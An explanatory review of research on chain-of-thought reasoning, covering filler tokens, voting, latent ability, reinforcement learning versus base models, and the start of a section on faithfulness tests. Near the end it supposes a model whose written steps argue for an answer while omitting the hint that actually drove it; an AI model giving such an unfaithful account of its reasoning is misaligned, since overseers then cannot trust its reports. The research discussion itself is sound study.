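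The 13% figure could be too low even as an estimate for parallel computation. Opus 4.5 may not be very good at using filler, whereas the network that Pfau and colleagues trained recovered 91% of the gain on a task that suited it. More filler did not help Opus 4.5, which scored 51.5% when the prompt counted to 1,000 and 50.2% when it counted to 3,000. The estimate could also be too high if some of the gain comes from side effects like those in Qwen3-235B.

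Greenblatt calculates that models that make good use of filler or repetition can solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long as those the models could otherwise solve. He estimates that the time horizon for immediate answers doubles every nine months, so this gain equals about three to four months of progress.

Models have improved much faster with written reasoning than without it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the time horizon without a chain of thought has doubled about every 373 days since 2019. METR's doubling time for software tasks with a chain of thought is 182 days. The two figures come from different kinds of tasks, but Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning that models write out.

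### Many short answers or one long chain?

Sampling many immediate answers and choosing the most common one also uses more computation. If written steps helped only because of the extra computation, this method should do about as well with the same number of tokens.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) compared chain-of-thought reasoning with immediate answers on a very simple task. The prompt gave each of a set of words a number, such as 17 for "apple" and −42 for "river", and the model had to add up the numbers for a list of words. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed with even four words at a time, while its reasoning version, R1, could handle more than 100. Voting over many immediate answers helped little and fell far short of a chain of thought, even when both used the same total number of tokens.

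Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so in principle a network could do it without written steps. DeepSeek-V3 evidently had not learned a reliable parallel method. Voting can't fix this because it only repeats the same flawed attempt.

Majority voting picks the answer a model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest of its answers widely, a vote over a hundred answers will almost always be right. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a small model trained on a number puzzle called CountDown wrote solutions without searching through alternatives. Its accuracy by majority vote was about the same as with a single attempt.

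Voting can help more when each attempt includes some reasoning. *L1* (2025) reports gains of more than 10% in some cases from voting over several chains of thought. But one longer chain almost always did better than voting with the same total number of tokens.

These comparisons don't set a limit on parallel computation in general, because the network can combine results from different filler positions before it answers, which separate attempts can't do. A long chain's content may also help in ways other than letting the model reuse results, so reuse may not explain all of the chain's advantage over a vote.

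Theory can isolate the part of the gain that comes from extra computation. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) considers a map with two separate roads, each passing through many towns. A model receives the map as a jumbled list of which towns are neighbors, along with the town at one end of a road and the towns at the far ends of both roads. It has to decide which of the two far towns is on the same road as the first town.

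Suppose each written step looks up the neighbors of one town, and each road has 20 links. A chain of 19 steps is enough to find the answer every time. But Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that with nine steps or fewer, no method can do better than a coin toss, because so few lookups can't connect the two ends of a road. Taking a vote among such chains doesn't help, since each chain's answer is no better than a guess.

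They also proved a similar result for transformers without assuming that each step looks up a town. One chain whose length grows polynomially with the number of towns can solve the problem, but a vote over even polynomially many chains of fixed length is barely better than guessing on large maps. The proof again relies on a widely believed but unproved assumption about TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can run all the short chains at once and count the votes, so voting adds no more depth than filler does.

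On more complicated maps with junctions and detours, a model that uses modestly shorter chains may need exponentially more of them to do as well, at least under the assumption about looking up towns. Experiments with small trained networks and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same kind of trade-off. Longer chains help on these maps mainly by letting the model reuse results, because it must find one town on the road before it can look up the next.

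## Does prompting for steps draw out an ability the model already had?

The case for a latent ability is strongest when the prompt contains no worked examples. Kojima and colleagues added only "Let's think step by step", and the model solved more problems than it did without the phrase. Its weights had not changed, so whatever allowed it to solve the extra problems must already have been in them.

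That much is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle what ability the weights held. The model might have been able to reach the answers without writing anything, or it might only have been able to write out a solution one step at a time. Prompts with worked examples raise a further doubt, because eight solved problems could teach a model a method it didn't know.

### Worked examples with bad reasoning

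If models learn how to reason from the examples in a prompt, bad examples should ruin their performance. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this by rewriting the steps in the examples so that they made no sense. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the question is how many are left after they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The rewritten solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get 39.

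A version of GPT-3 solved 15.4% of 800 GSM8K problems when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid steps, and 39.5% when the steps were invalid. Invalid steps therefore produced 73% of the improvement that valid steps did (24.1 of 33.1 points). When the model solved a problem after seeing invalid steps, it had almost always written sound steps rather than imitating the bad logic.

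Other changes to the examples lowered accuracy more. Putting the parts of each solution in a random order cut it to 23.1%. When the steps used random numbers and wording from unrelated problems, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no steps. The examples seem to have worked mainly by showing the model that it should write steps, in order, about the things mentioned in the question.

The result holds for some later models and other tasks. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did about as well on GSM8K with invalid examples as with valid ones. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, illogical examples worked nearly as well as valid ones and better than examples with only answers.

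This is good evidence that the examples were not teaching arithmetic. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models gain much of their reasoning ability in pretraining is less certain. In their early tests, the original GPT-3 gained little from worked examples, so the later training that taught GPT-3 to follow instructions may have supplied part of that ability. The experiments also changed only the steps in the prompt, so they don't show that a model could make the same mistakes in its own steps and still get the right answer.

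### Solutions among the less likely replies

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave a base model, PaLM-2 Large, questions without examples or a request for steps, and looked at replies it would not normally produce.

A program usually builds a reply by choosing the most probable token at each step, which is called greedy decoding. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most probable first tokens and had the model continue greedily from each one. One of their problems asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. The model's normal reply was "$60.00", but the reply that began with the tenth most probable token worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

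To choose among the ten replies without knowing the right answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternatives:

Δ = (1/*m*) Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. Suppose the answer is "64", and the top two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05 at the "6" and 0.80 and 0.10 at the "4". The gaps are 0.85 and 0.70, so Δ, their average, is 0.775. In the glasses problem, Δ was 0.029 for the immediate answer of $60 and 0.994 for the $64 that followed written steps. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the reply with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought.

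Choosing replies this way raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. Asking for steps in the prompt raised it to 75.1%, so the method achieved 70% of that gain without asking for steps. Taking the most common answer from ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6%, because the model nearly always began with an answer.

The confidence measure is fragile because it depends on knowing which tokens are the answer. According to *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), locating the answer by having the model restate it often reduces accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith to about the level of greedy decoding. This makes the method less practical but doesn't affect the finding that sound solutions were among the model's possible replies.

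Forcing the first token also works much like adding a very short prompt. Kojima and colleagues got most of their gain on MultiArith from the single word "First,". In both cases, a small change at the start led the model to write a solution it could already write.

The evidence for a latent ability was weaker on harder tasks. Wang and Zhou asked a model whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each flipped it or left it alone. Their method raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model could usually find a correct solution that took one or two steps, but struggled with three or more. In arithmetic with brackets, it tended to calculate from left to right regardless of the correct order. On these tasks, worked examples seemed to teach the model a procedure, such as writing down the current state after every step.

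### Strengthening a feature inside the network

A third way to get a model to reason is to change the network's activations without changing the text. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features active when a prompt asked for steps with those active when it asked for an immediate answer. They then strengthened the most promising features, one at a time, and kept those that improved accuracy.

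In the main test, the researchers prompted the model to answer directly and strengthened the chosen features only while it produced its first token. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved and, in brackets, the average number of tokens written.

| Model | Asked to answer directly | Same prompt, features strengthened | Asked for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
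| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) |

One feature was enough for both Llama models. Strengthening randomly chosen features in the smaller model gave an average of 26.1%, so the choice of feature mattered.

The models still wrote steps, so these results don't prove that they can reason without writing. Strengthening the feature changed Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first token from something like "$" or "16" to "Let", a common way to start an explanation, and made its replies five times as long. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 53 tokens, which is plenty for a few lines of arithmetic. The experiment does suggest that much of an ordinary chain of thought is unnecessary, since the 70B model used a fifth of the text and still got 42 of the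 49 points gained by writing full steps.

The feature acts more like a switch for starting to write a solution than a measure of reasoning. It was more active when the prompt asked for steps, but its activity did not predict whether the answer would be correct. Strengthening it after the first token had little effect.

He and colleagues argue that their features do more than trigger writing. When they suppressed 25 of them while Qwen3-4B wrote out its steps, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, even though the replies were slightly longer. Either at least some of these features help the model write correct solutions, or suppressing so many at every token disrupts other computation the model needs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a related argument about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

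### The mirage dispute

These experiments all used tasks that resemble text the models had probably seen in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that this resemblance explains why writing out steps works. They say a model reproduces patterns from its training text, and its apparent reasoning disappears when a problem differs from those patterns.

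Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what is in a leading model's training text, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own models from scratch. The models learned two operations on four-letter strings. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and the other moves the last letter to the front, so LAMP becomes YNZC and then CYNZ. The training examples showed the result of each operation as a step.

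The models were right 100% of the time on combinations of operations they had trained on, but only 0.01% of the time on a new combination of familiar operations. They also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to make the length four. Adding a meaningless token to the question caused further mistakes.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about modern systems. He also argues that applying fixed operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing direction when one fails. The paper also has no human comparison, though people too reason badly outside the fields they know.

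The current version of the paper answers the point about size fairly well, reporting similar failures in models with up to 3 billion parameters and similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B after further training on the letter tasks. The narrow training is a more serious problem. Training on only a few combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn each operation separately, however large the model is. Ordinary text, by contrast, combines familiar steps in a huge number of ways.

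Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + Λ × Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data

In this formula, Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, and Λ is a constant that depends on the model and the task. The theorem allows error to grow as problems become less familiar, but a model that solved every unfamiliar problem perfectly would also satisfy the inequality. The evidence for the mirage therefore comes from the experiments.

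In one of those experiments, however, adding examples of a new combination quickly fixed the failure, even though they made up less than a thousandth of the data. So few examples could hardly have taught the models the letter operations from scratch. The models probably had most of what they needed already, so this looks like a latent ability that light training brought out, although the fix might apply only to that one combination.

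Theorists have since described conditions under which written steps do help with unfamiliar problems. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) shows that a model can solve problems unlike any in its training data if each step is of a familiar kind. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives an example in which this seems possible even with no overlap between the test and training questions. Prystawski and colleagues use the same idea to explain how steps join facts that a model learned separately.

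This is compatible with the letter models' results. If a network's training data included no questions that require the same operation twice in a row, even the first step of such a question may be unfamiliar. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that models can fall anywhere between following precise steps and matching statistical patterns, depending on the structure of their training data. The mirage experiments show that a model can write correct-looking steps without having learned a general method. Whether a particular large model has learned one has to be determined separately for each kind of task.

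### Facts the model had stored

The clearest cases in which a model already had the answer involve simple facts, which require no calculation. On earlier benchmarks, writing out steps helped little with simple factual questions, but two studies from 2026 found sizable gains on harder ones.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the facts a model has stored from those it can recall. For example, they asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it, without thinking, when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two in the reverse direction, such as asking for the club instead of the band.

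Of 2,150 facts, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without thinking. With thinking, reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without it, and no more than about 20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions.

Some of this difference may arise because facts that a model hasn't stored are also harder to infer from other knowledge. The passages could also have helped the models guess some answers. But when a model can produce a fact immediately in one context and only after thinking in another, the simplest explanation is that thinking helped it find a fact it had already stored.

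*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how thinking affects pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. For example, a model that answers correctly 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of doing so at least once in 100 samples. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models tested, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It therefore brought out correct answers that the models would rarely have given without it, even in many attempts.

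Part of the gain from thinking did not depend on useful text. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, up from 20.6% with thinking off. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the benefit came partly from the extra tokens. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition made the results worse.

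Related facts helped too. With thinking off, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its thoughts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking off. The model again answered correctly, but when given meaningless text of a similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Thoughts that contained a false fact were less likely to end in a correct answer, even among attempts at the same question.

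Reasoning models may not make full use of reasoning to recall facts by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling such models to think step by step improved their factual recall but not their mathematics. This is probably because their training had already taught them to write good steps for mathematics, but not to search their memory, for example by listing Australia's cities before naming its capital.

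### Two senses of "already there"

A person who has learned long multiplication already has the ability to work out 4,836 × 729 on paper, even if they have never memorized the product, 3,525,444. A language model can have a latent ability in the same way. It may be able to write each step of a solution and use each result in the next step, even if it doesn't contain the solution before it starts to write.

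The experiments with invalid examples, forced first tokens and strengthened features all reveal an ability of this kind. In each one, the model wrote steps before giving its better answers, and nobody showed that it already had those answers. The glasses problem is slight evidence that it did not, because the model barely preferred its immediate answer to the next most likely one. To show that an answer was already there, researchers need a way to get it out without written steps. Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia passages provide one for facts. If a problem needs more serial computation than the model's layers can do, the model cannot have a complete hidden solution before it writes any steps.

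A single chain of thought can both draw out knowledge the model already had and help it work out something new. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 whether celebrities were born in an even or an odd year. Its normal replies were right 57% of the time, little better than chance, but their decoding method raised this to 95%. In the reply about Nicolas Cage, the model first wrote "1964" and then "an even year". It had stored the year, but it probably worked out that the year was even only after writing it down.

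## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or draw it out?

Unlike a prompt, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. If a reasoning model solves problems that its base model got wrong, the training may have taught it something new, or it may only have made the model more likely to write solutions that the base model already wrote occasionally.

The training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes a group of responses to each problem, and the program gives a response one point if its final answer is correct and none if it isn't. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, then compares each response with the rest of its group:

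advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct responses more likely and those in wrong ones less likely. The model can learn only from its own responses, because nobody grades the individual steps or shows it a solution.

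### When the base model catches up

Researchers usually look for new abilities with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. For a test with *T* problems,

pass@k = (1/*T*) Σ (1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*)

where *p*ᵢ is the model's chance of solving problem *i* in a single attempt. Imagine a base model with a 5% chance on every problem. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

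| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is 12 times as likely as the base model to be right on its first attempt. But the base model matches it at 18 attempts and then overtakes it, because training has made some solutions certain and eliminated others.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same kind of crossing in real models. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning were ahead with one attempt, but their base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva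 benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Further training made the trade-off worse. In one run, the share of training problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 kept falling.

Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already write. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's responses about as high a probability as its own most likely responses, though this was tested on only two problems. The base model's rare solutions to the hardest AIME problems tended to be long and to include checks of earlier steps. These findings therefore concern the ability to write out a solution rather than to answer immediately.

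Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 clearly outperformed its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. This may be because the stronger model's solutions can include methods that the smaller one would never have tried.

### Getting the gain without the training

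If reinforcement learning only makes a model favor its most likely solutions, sampling differently from the base model should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model can write only three responses, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Power sampling changes these to 61%, 19% and 19%. Low-temperature sampling, which sharpens one token at a time, can instead make the most likely response less likely. If both 30% responses start with the same word and the 40% response starts with a different one, the shared word has a 60% chance. Sharpening raises that to 84%, and the 40% response falls to 16%.

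A model can write too many possible responses to list, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The model writes a block of text, then repeatedly goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program usually keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability than the old one. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

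| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 86% of the gain from training, and low-temperature sampling alone achieved more than half. Sampling less randomly from the base model therefore reproduces much of the apparent benefit of training. The Phi result is less informative because training barely improved that model on MATH500 and made it worse at programming.

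Power sampling does not seem to work on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to two Qwen3 base models and found no consistent gain on AIME problems. Even on MATH500, it raised the smaller model's score only from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after training. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the weak results may be partly due to the sampler handling long solutions poorly, even ones the model could otherwise have written.

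Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices that made the trained model better. They generated text with the base model but used the trained model's favored token whenever the two models differed, which happened at about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. The combination solved 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the trained model's gain.

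Part of this came from the first word, since the trained model always began with "Alright" and making the base model do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The later choices mattered more, and inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce their effect. When the base model used its own top choice instead of the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, it solved only 14.7% of the problems.

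In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in reasoning models' chains of thought into five to 15 kinds. For each kind, they found a vector that made the base model reason in that way when added to its activations. The base model then wrote its own solutions, and wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the researchers added the vector for the kind of reasoning the reasoning model was using.

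For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the method recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. The largest base model's score rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, where its trained version scored 97.2%, and from 61.1% to 81.8% on MATH500, where its trained version scored 95.8%. Adding random numbers instead made the base models worse. For four distilled models, the method recovered only 11% of the gap, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation adds something new.

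Both experiments show that a base model can do most of what a reasoning model does if something directs it at a few important points. But in both cases, the reasoning model gave those directions. The base model did not check results or try different approaches at the right times on its own, and choosing those times well is a large part of being good at mathematics.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. Random guessing among these has an 89% chance of solving a given problem within 64 attempts. The untrained model solved them all, but it took 8,192 attempts.

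Dragoi and colleagues prefer to count the problems a model solves in at least a certain share of its attempts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of mathematics problems that differed from its training problems. Before training with GRPO, it solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After training, those figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

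This measure rules out most lucky guesses, but it can also hide latent ability. The hypothetical base model with a 5% chance of solving each problem would score zero at either threshold, even if it reached all its correct answers by sound reasoning. Both sides of the dispute also already agree that training makes models more reliable.

A more direct solution is to grade the steps as well as the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, did this for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. Another AI model judged the steps, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. When solutions counted only if both the steps and the answer were correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts,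 up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding only final answers can improve the reasoning steps. Suppose that sound steps lead to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed steps 30% of the time, and that a fifth of the responses have sound steps. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Responses with sound steps tend to score above this average and the others below it, so training makes sound steps more common although nobody grades them. The proof assumes that the model already writes some sound solutions, so it doesn't explain how training could create sound reasoning in a model that has none.

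Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the base model's correct responses to the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 GSM8K problems, at least one response had sound steps. The same was true of five of the six AIME problems that they could judge clearly. The crossing also occurred in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. So guessing probably explains only some of the base models' success after many attempts, and more of it when there are few possible answers. Wen and colleagues covered more problems than people could easily read, but their result depends on the AI judge's accuracy.

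### Longer training and unfamiliar puzzles

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. It suggested that earlier experiments often covered only one field, such as mathematics, and ended before the model began to explore.

Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 fell as training continued in Yue and colleagues' experiment. The range of problems may matter more. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on problems from six fields. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another field. They improved much at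 logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables only when they trained on that kind of problem.

Cheng and colleagues think the reason is that base models have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training draws out skills in those fields. The other fields are less common in the earlier training data, so the model has to learn more. This is plausible, but a latent skill might also need training in its own field to draw it out.

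Their results on Zebra puzzles are stronger evidence of a new ability. In these puzzles, a solver combines clues such as "the doctor lives next to the red house" to work out who lives where. Both final models, trained on a mixture of all six fields, achieved higher pass@k than their base models. On other tasks, the comparison varied with model size and sampling settings, so a crossing of the pass@k curves in one experiment doesn't establish a general law.

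The model's earlier training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a checkpoint saved during pretraining and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. It suggests that reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model if it has already been fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same questions. That doesn't easily explain Yue and colleagues' results in mathematics, because their base models had no such fine-tuning. In many of their comparisons, 32 attempts would also have been too few to show the base model overtaking the trained one.

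### Problems within reach and problems beyond it

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that training draws out existing ability. After training, a small Qwen model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. When the base model was given 64 attempts at each of these problems, it solved all 29.

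But the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of its attempts on average, and it had a 60% chance of solving one at least once in four attempts. A model that succeeds almost one time in four can plainly solve a problem, even if its most likely response is wrong. The result is good evidence about easy problems, but it doesn't show what happens with problems the base model almost never solves.

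Du and colleagues also found that much of the early gain had little to do with reasoning. In a short training run, another small model's score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when only answers in the required tags counted. The share of responses with those tags rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, and accuracy changed much less when graders ignored the tags. But a further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy without the tag requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

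*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning changes what a model tends to write but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors much the same.

The training method makes it hard for a model to learn from very difficult problems, the ones that could extend its ability the most. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, each score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, this happens in more than 99% of groups.

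In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems just within its reach and those just beyond it. They trained the model on a teacher's detailed solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied further reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times, choosing new problems as the model improved.

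This curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points on two years of AIME problems and MATH500, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few well-chosen solutions seem to have let the models learn from problems that they could not learn from without help. But the solutions brought in outside knowledge, as distillation does, so the gain is not evidence about reinforcement learning by itself.

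Some of the gain may also not reflect better reasoning. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH500 problems on its first attempt before the curriculum, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of that model. Many of its answers may have failed the tests because they were unfinished or in the wrong format, and a curriculum could fix those faults without teaching any mathematics.

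*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found signs of new ability with ordinary reinforcement learning and no teacher. Some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training. The overall pass@256 score can hide such progress. If a model learns to solve five new problems but stops solving eight that it used to solve occasionally, its score falls.

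The paper attributes the losses to overtraining on problems that the model can already solve. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level, presumably because later attempts sometimes succeeded and gave it something to learn from. Some of the newly solved problems may already have been within the base model's reach, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

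### Is a rare success a latent ability?

Reinforcement learning can't reward a response that the model never writes, so, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, standard training cannot reach an output that has zero probability. But language models normally give every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write every solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their comparison is meaningful because it uses practical numbers of attempts. Whether a solution appears in the base model's samples therefore depends on how many samples researchers take.

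pass@k also gives the model credit for a choice that it didn't make. If one of 256 responses is correct, the checking program finds it, and the model may have no idea which one it is. A chess player who always has the best move on a list of 30 candidates is still a weak player. Training gives the model some of the knowledge it needs to choose, such as which token to write at the 4% of points where Zhang and colleagues' two models disagreed. In that sense, training adds an ability even if every solution was already among the base model's samples.

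The view that training mainly draws out existing ability fits best when training is fairly short, the subject is familiar and the base model already succeeds fairly often. New ability is more likely when puzzles are unfamiliar, when training concentrates on problems the model can't yet solve, or when a teacher supplies some of the solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* similarly attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

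Success in the base model's samples is good evidence of latent ability if it happens much more often than guessing would allow and the steps are sound. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, especially on long problems. Suppose a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves a two-step problem in 1% of attempts, so it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). It would solve a ten-step problem only once in ten billion attempts, on average. If training on short problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the ten-step problem 60% of the time. Judged by pass@256, training drew out the ability to solve the short problem but created the ability to solve the long one, even though it improved the same skill in both.

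## Does the answer depend on what the steps say?

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on the steps before it by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes too. If a model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and then adds 6, changing the 3 to a 4 should change its answer from 9 to 10.

Whether the answer depends on the steps is a separate question from whether the steps accurately describe how the model reached it. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favors option B, and the model writes a one-sided argument for B, then answers B. Suppose also that it would have answered C without the argument. The answer then depends on the steps, but the steps leave out the professor's opinion, which is why the model argued for B. Steps can also be accurate without affecting the answer, if the model could have solved the problem without them.

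Testing whether the answer depends on the steps is still useful. If the steps have no effect on the answer, we have much less reason to trust them as an explanation of it.

### Four tests from 2023

The best-known tests are in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic altered the reasoning that a 175-billion-parameter model wrote before answering multiple-choice questions. The questions came from eight collections, and the reasoning was usually three to six sentences long.

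In one test, researchers cut the chain off after a given sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. In another, they inserted an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

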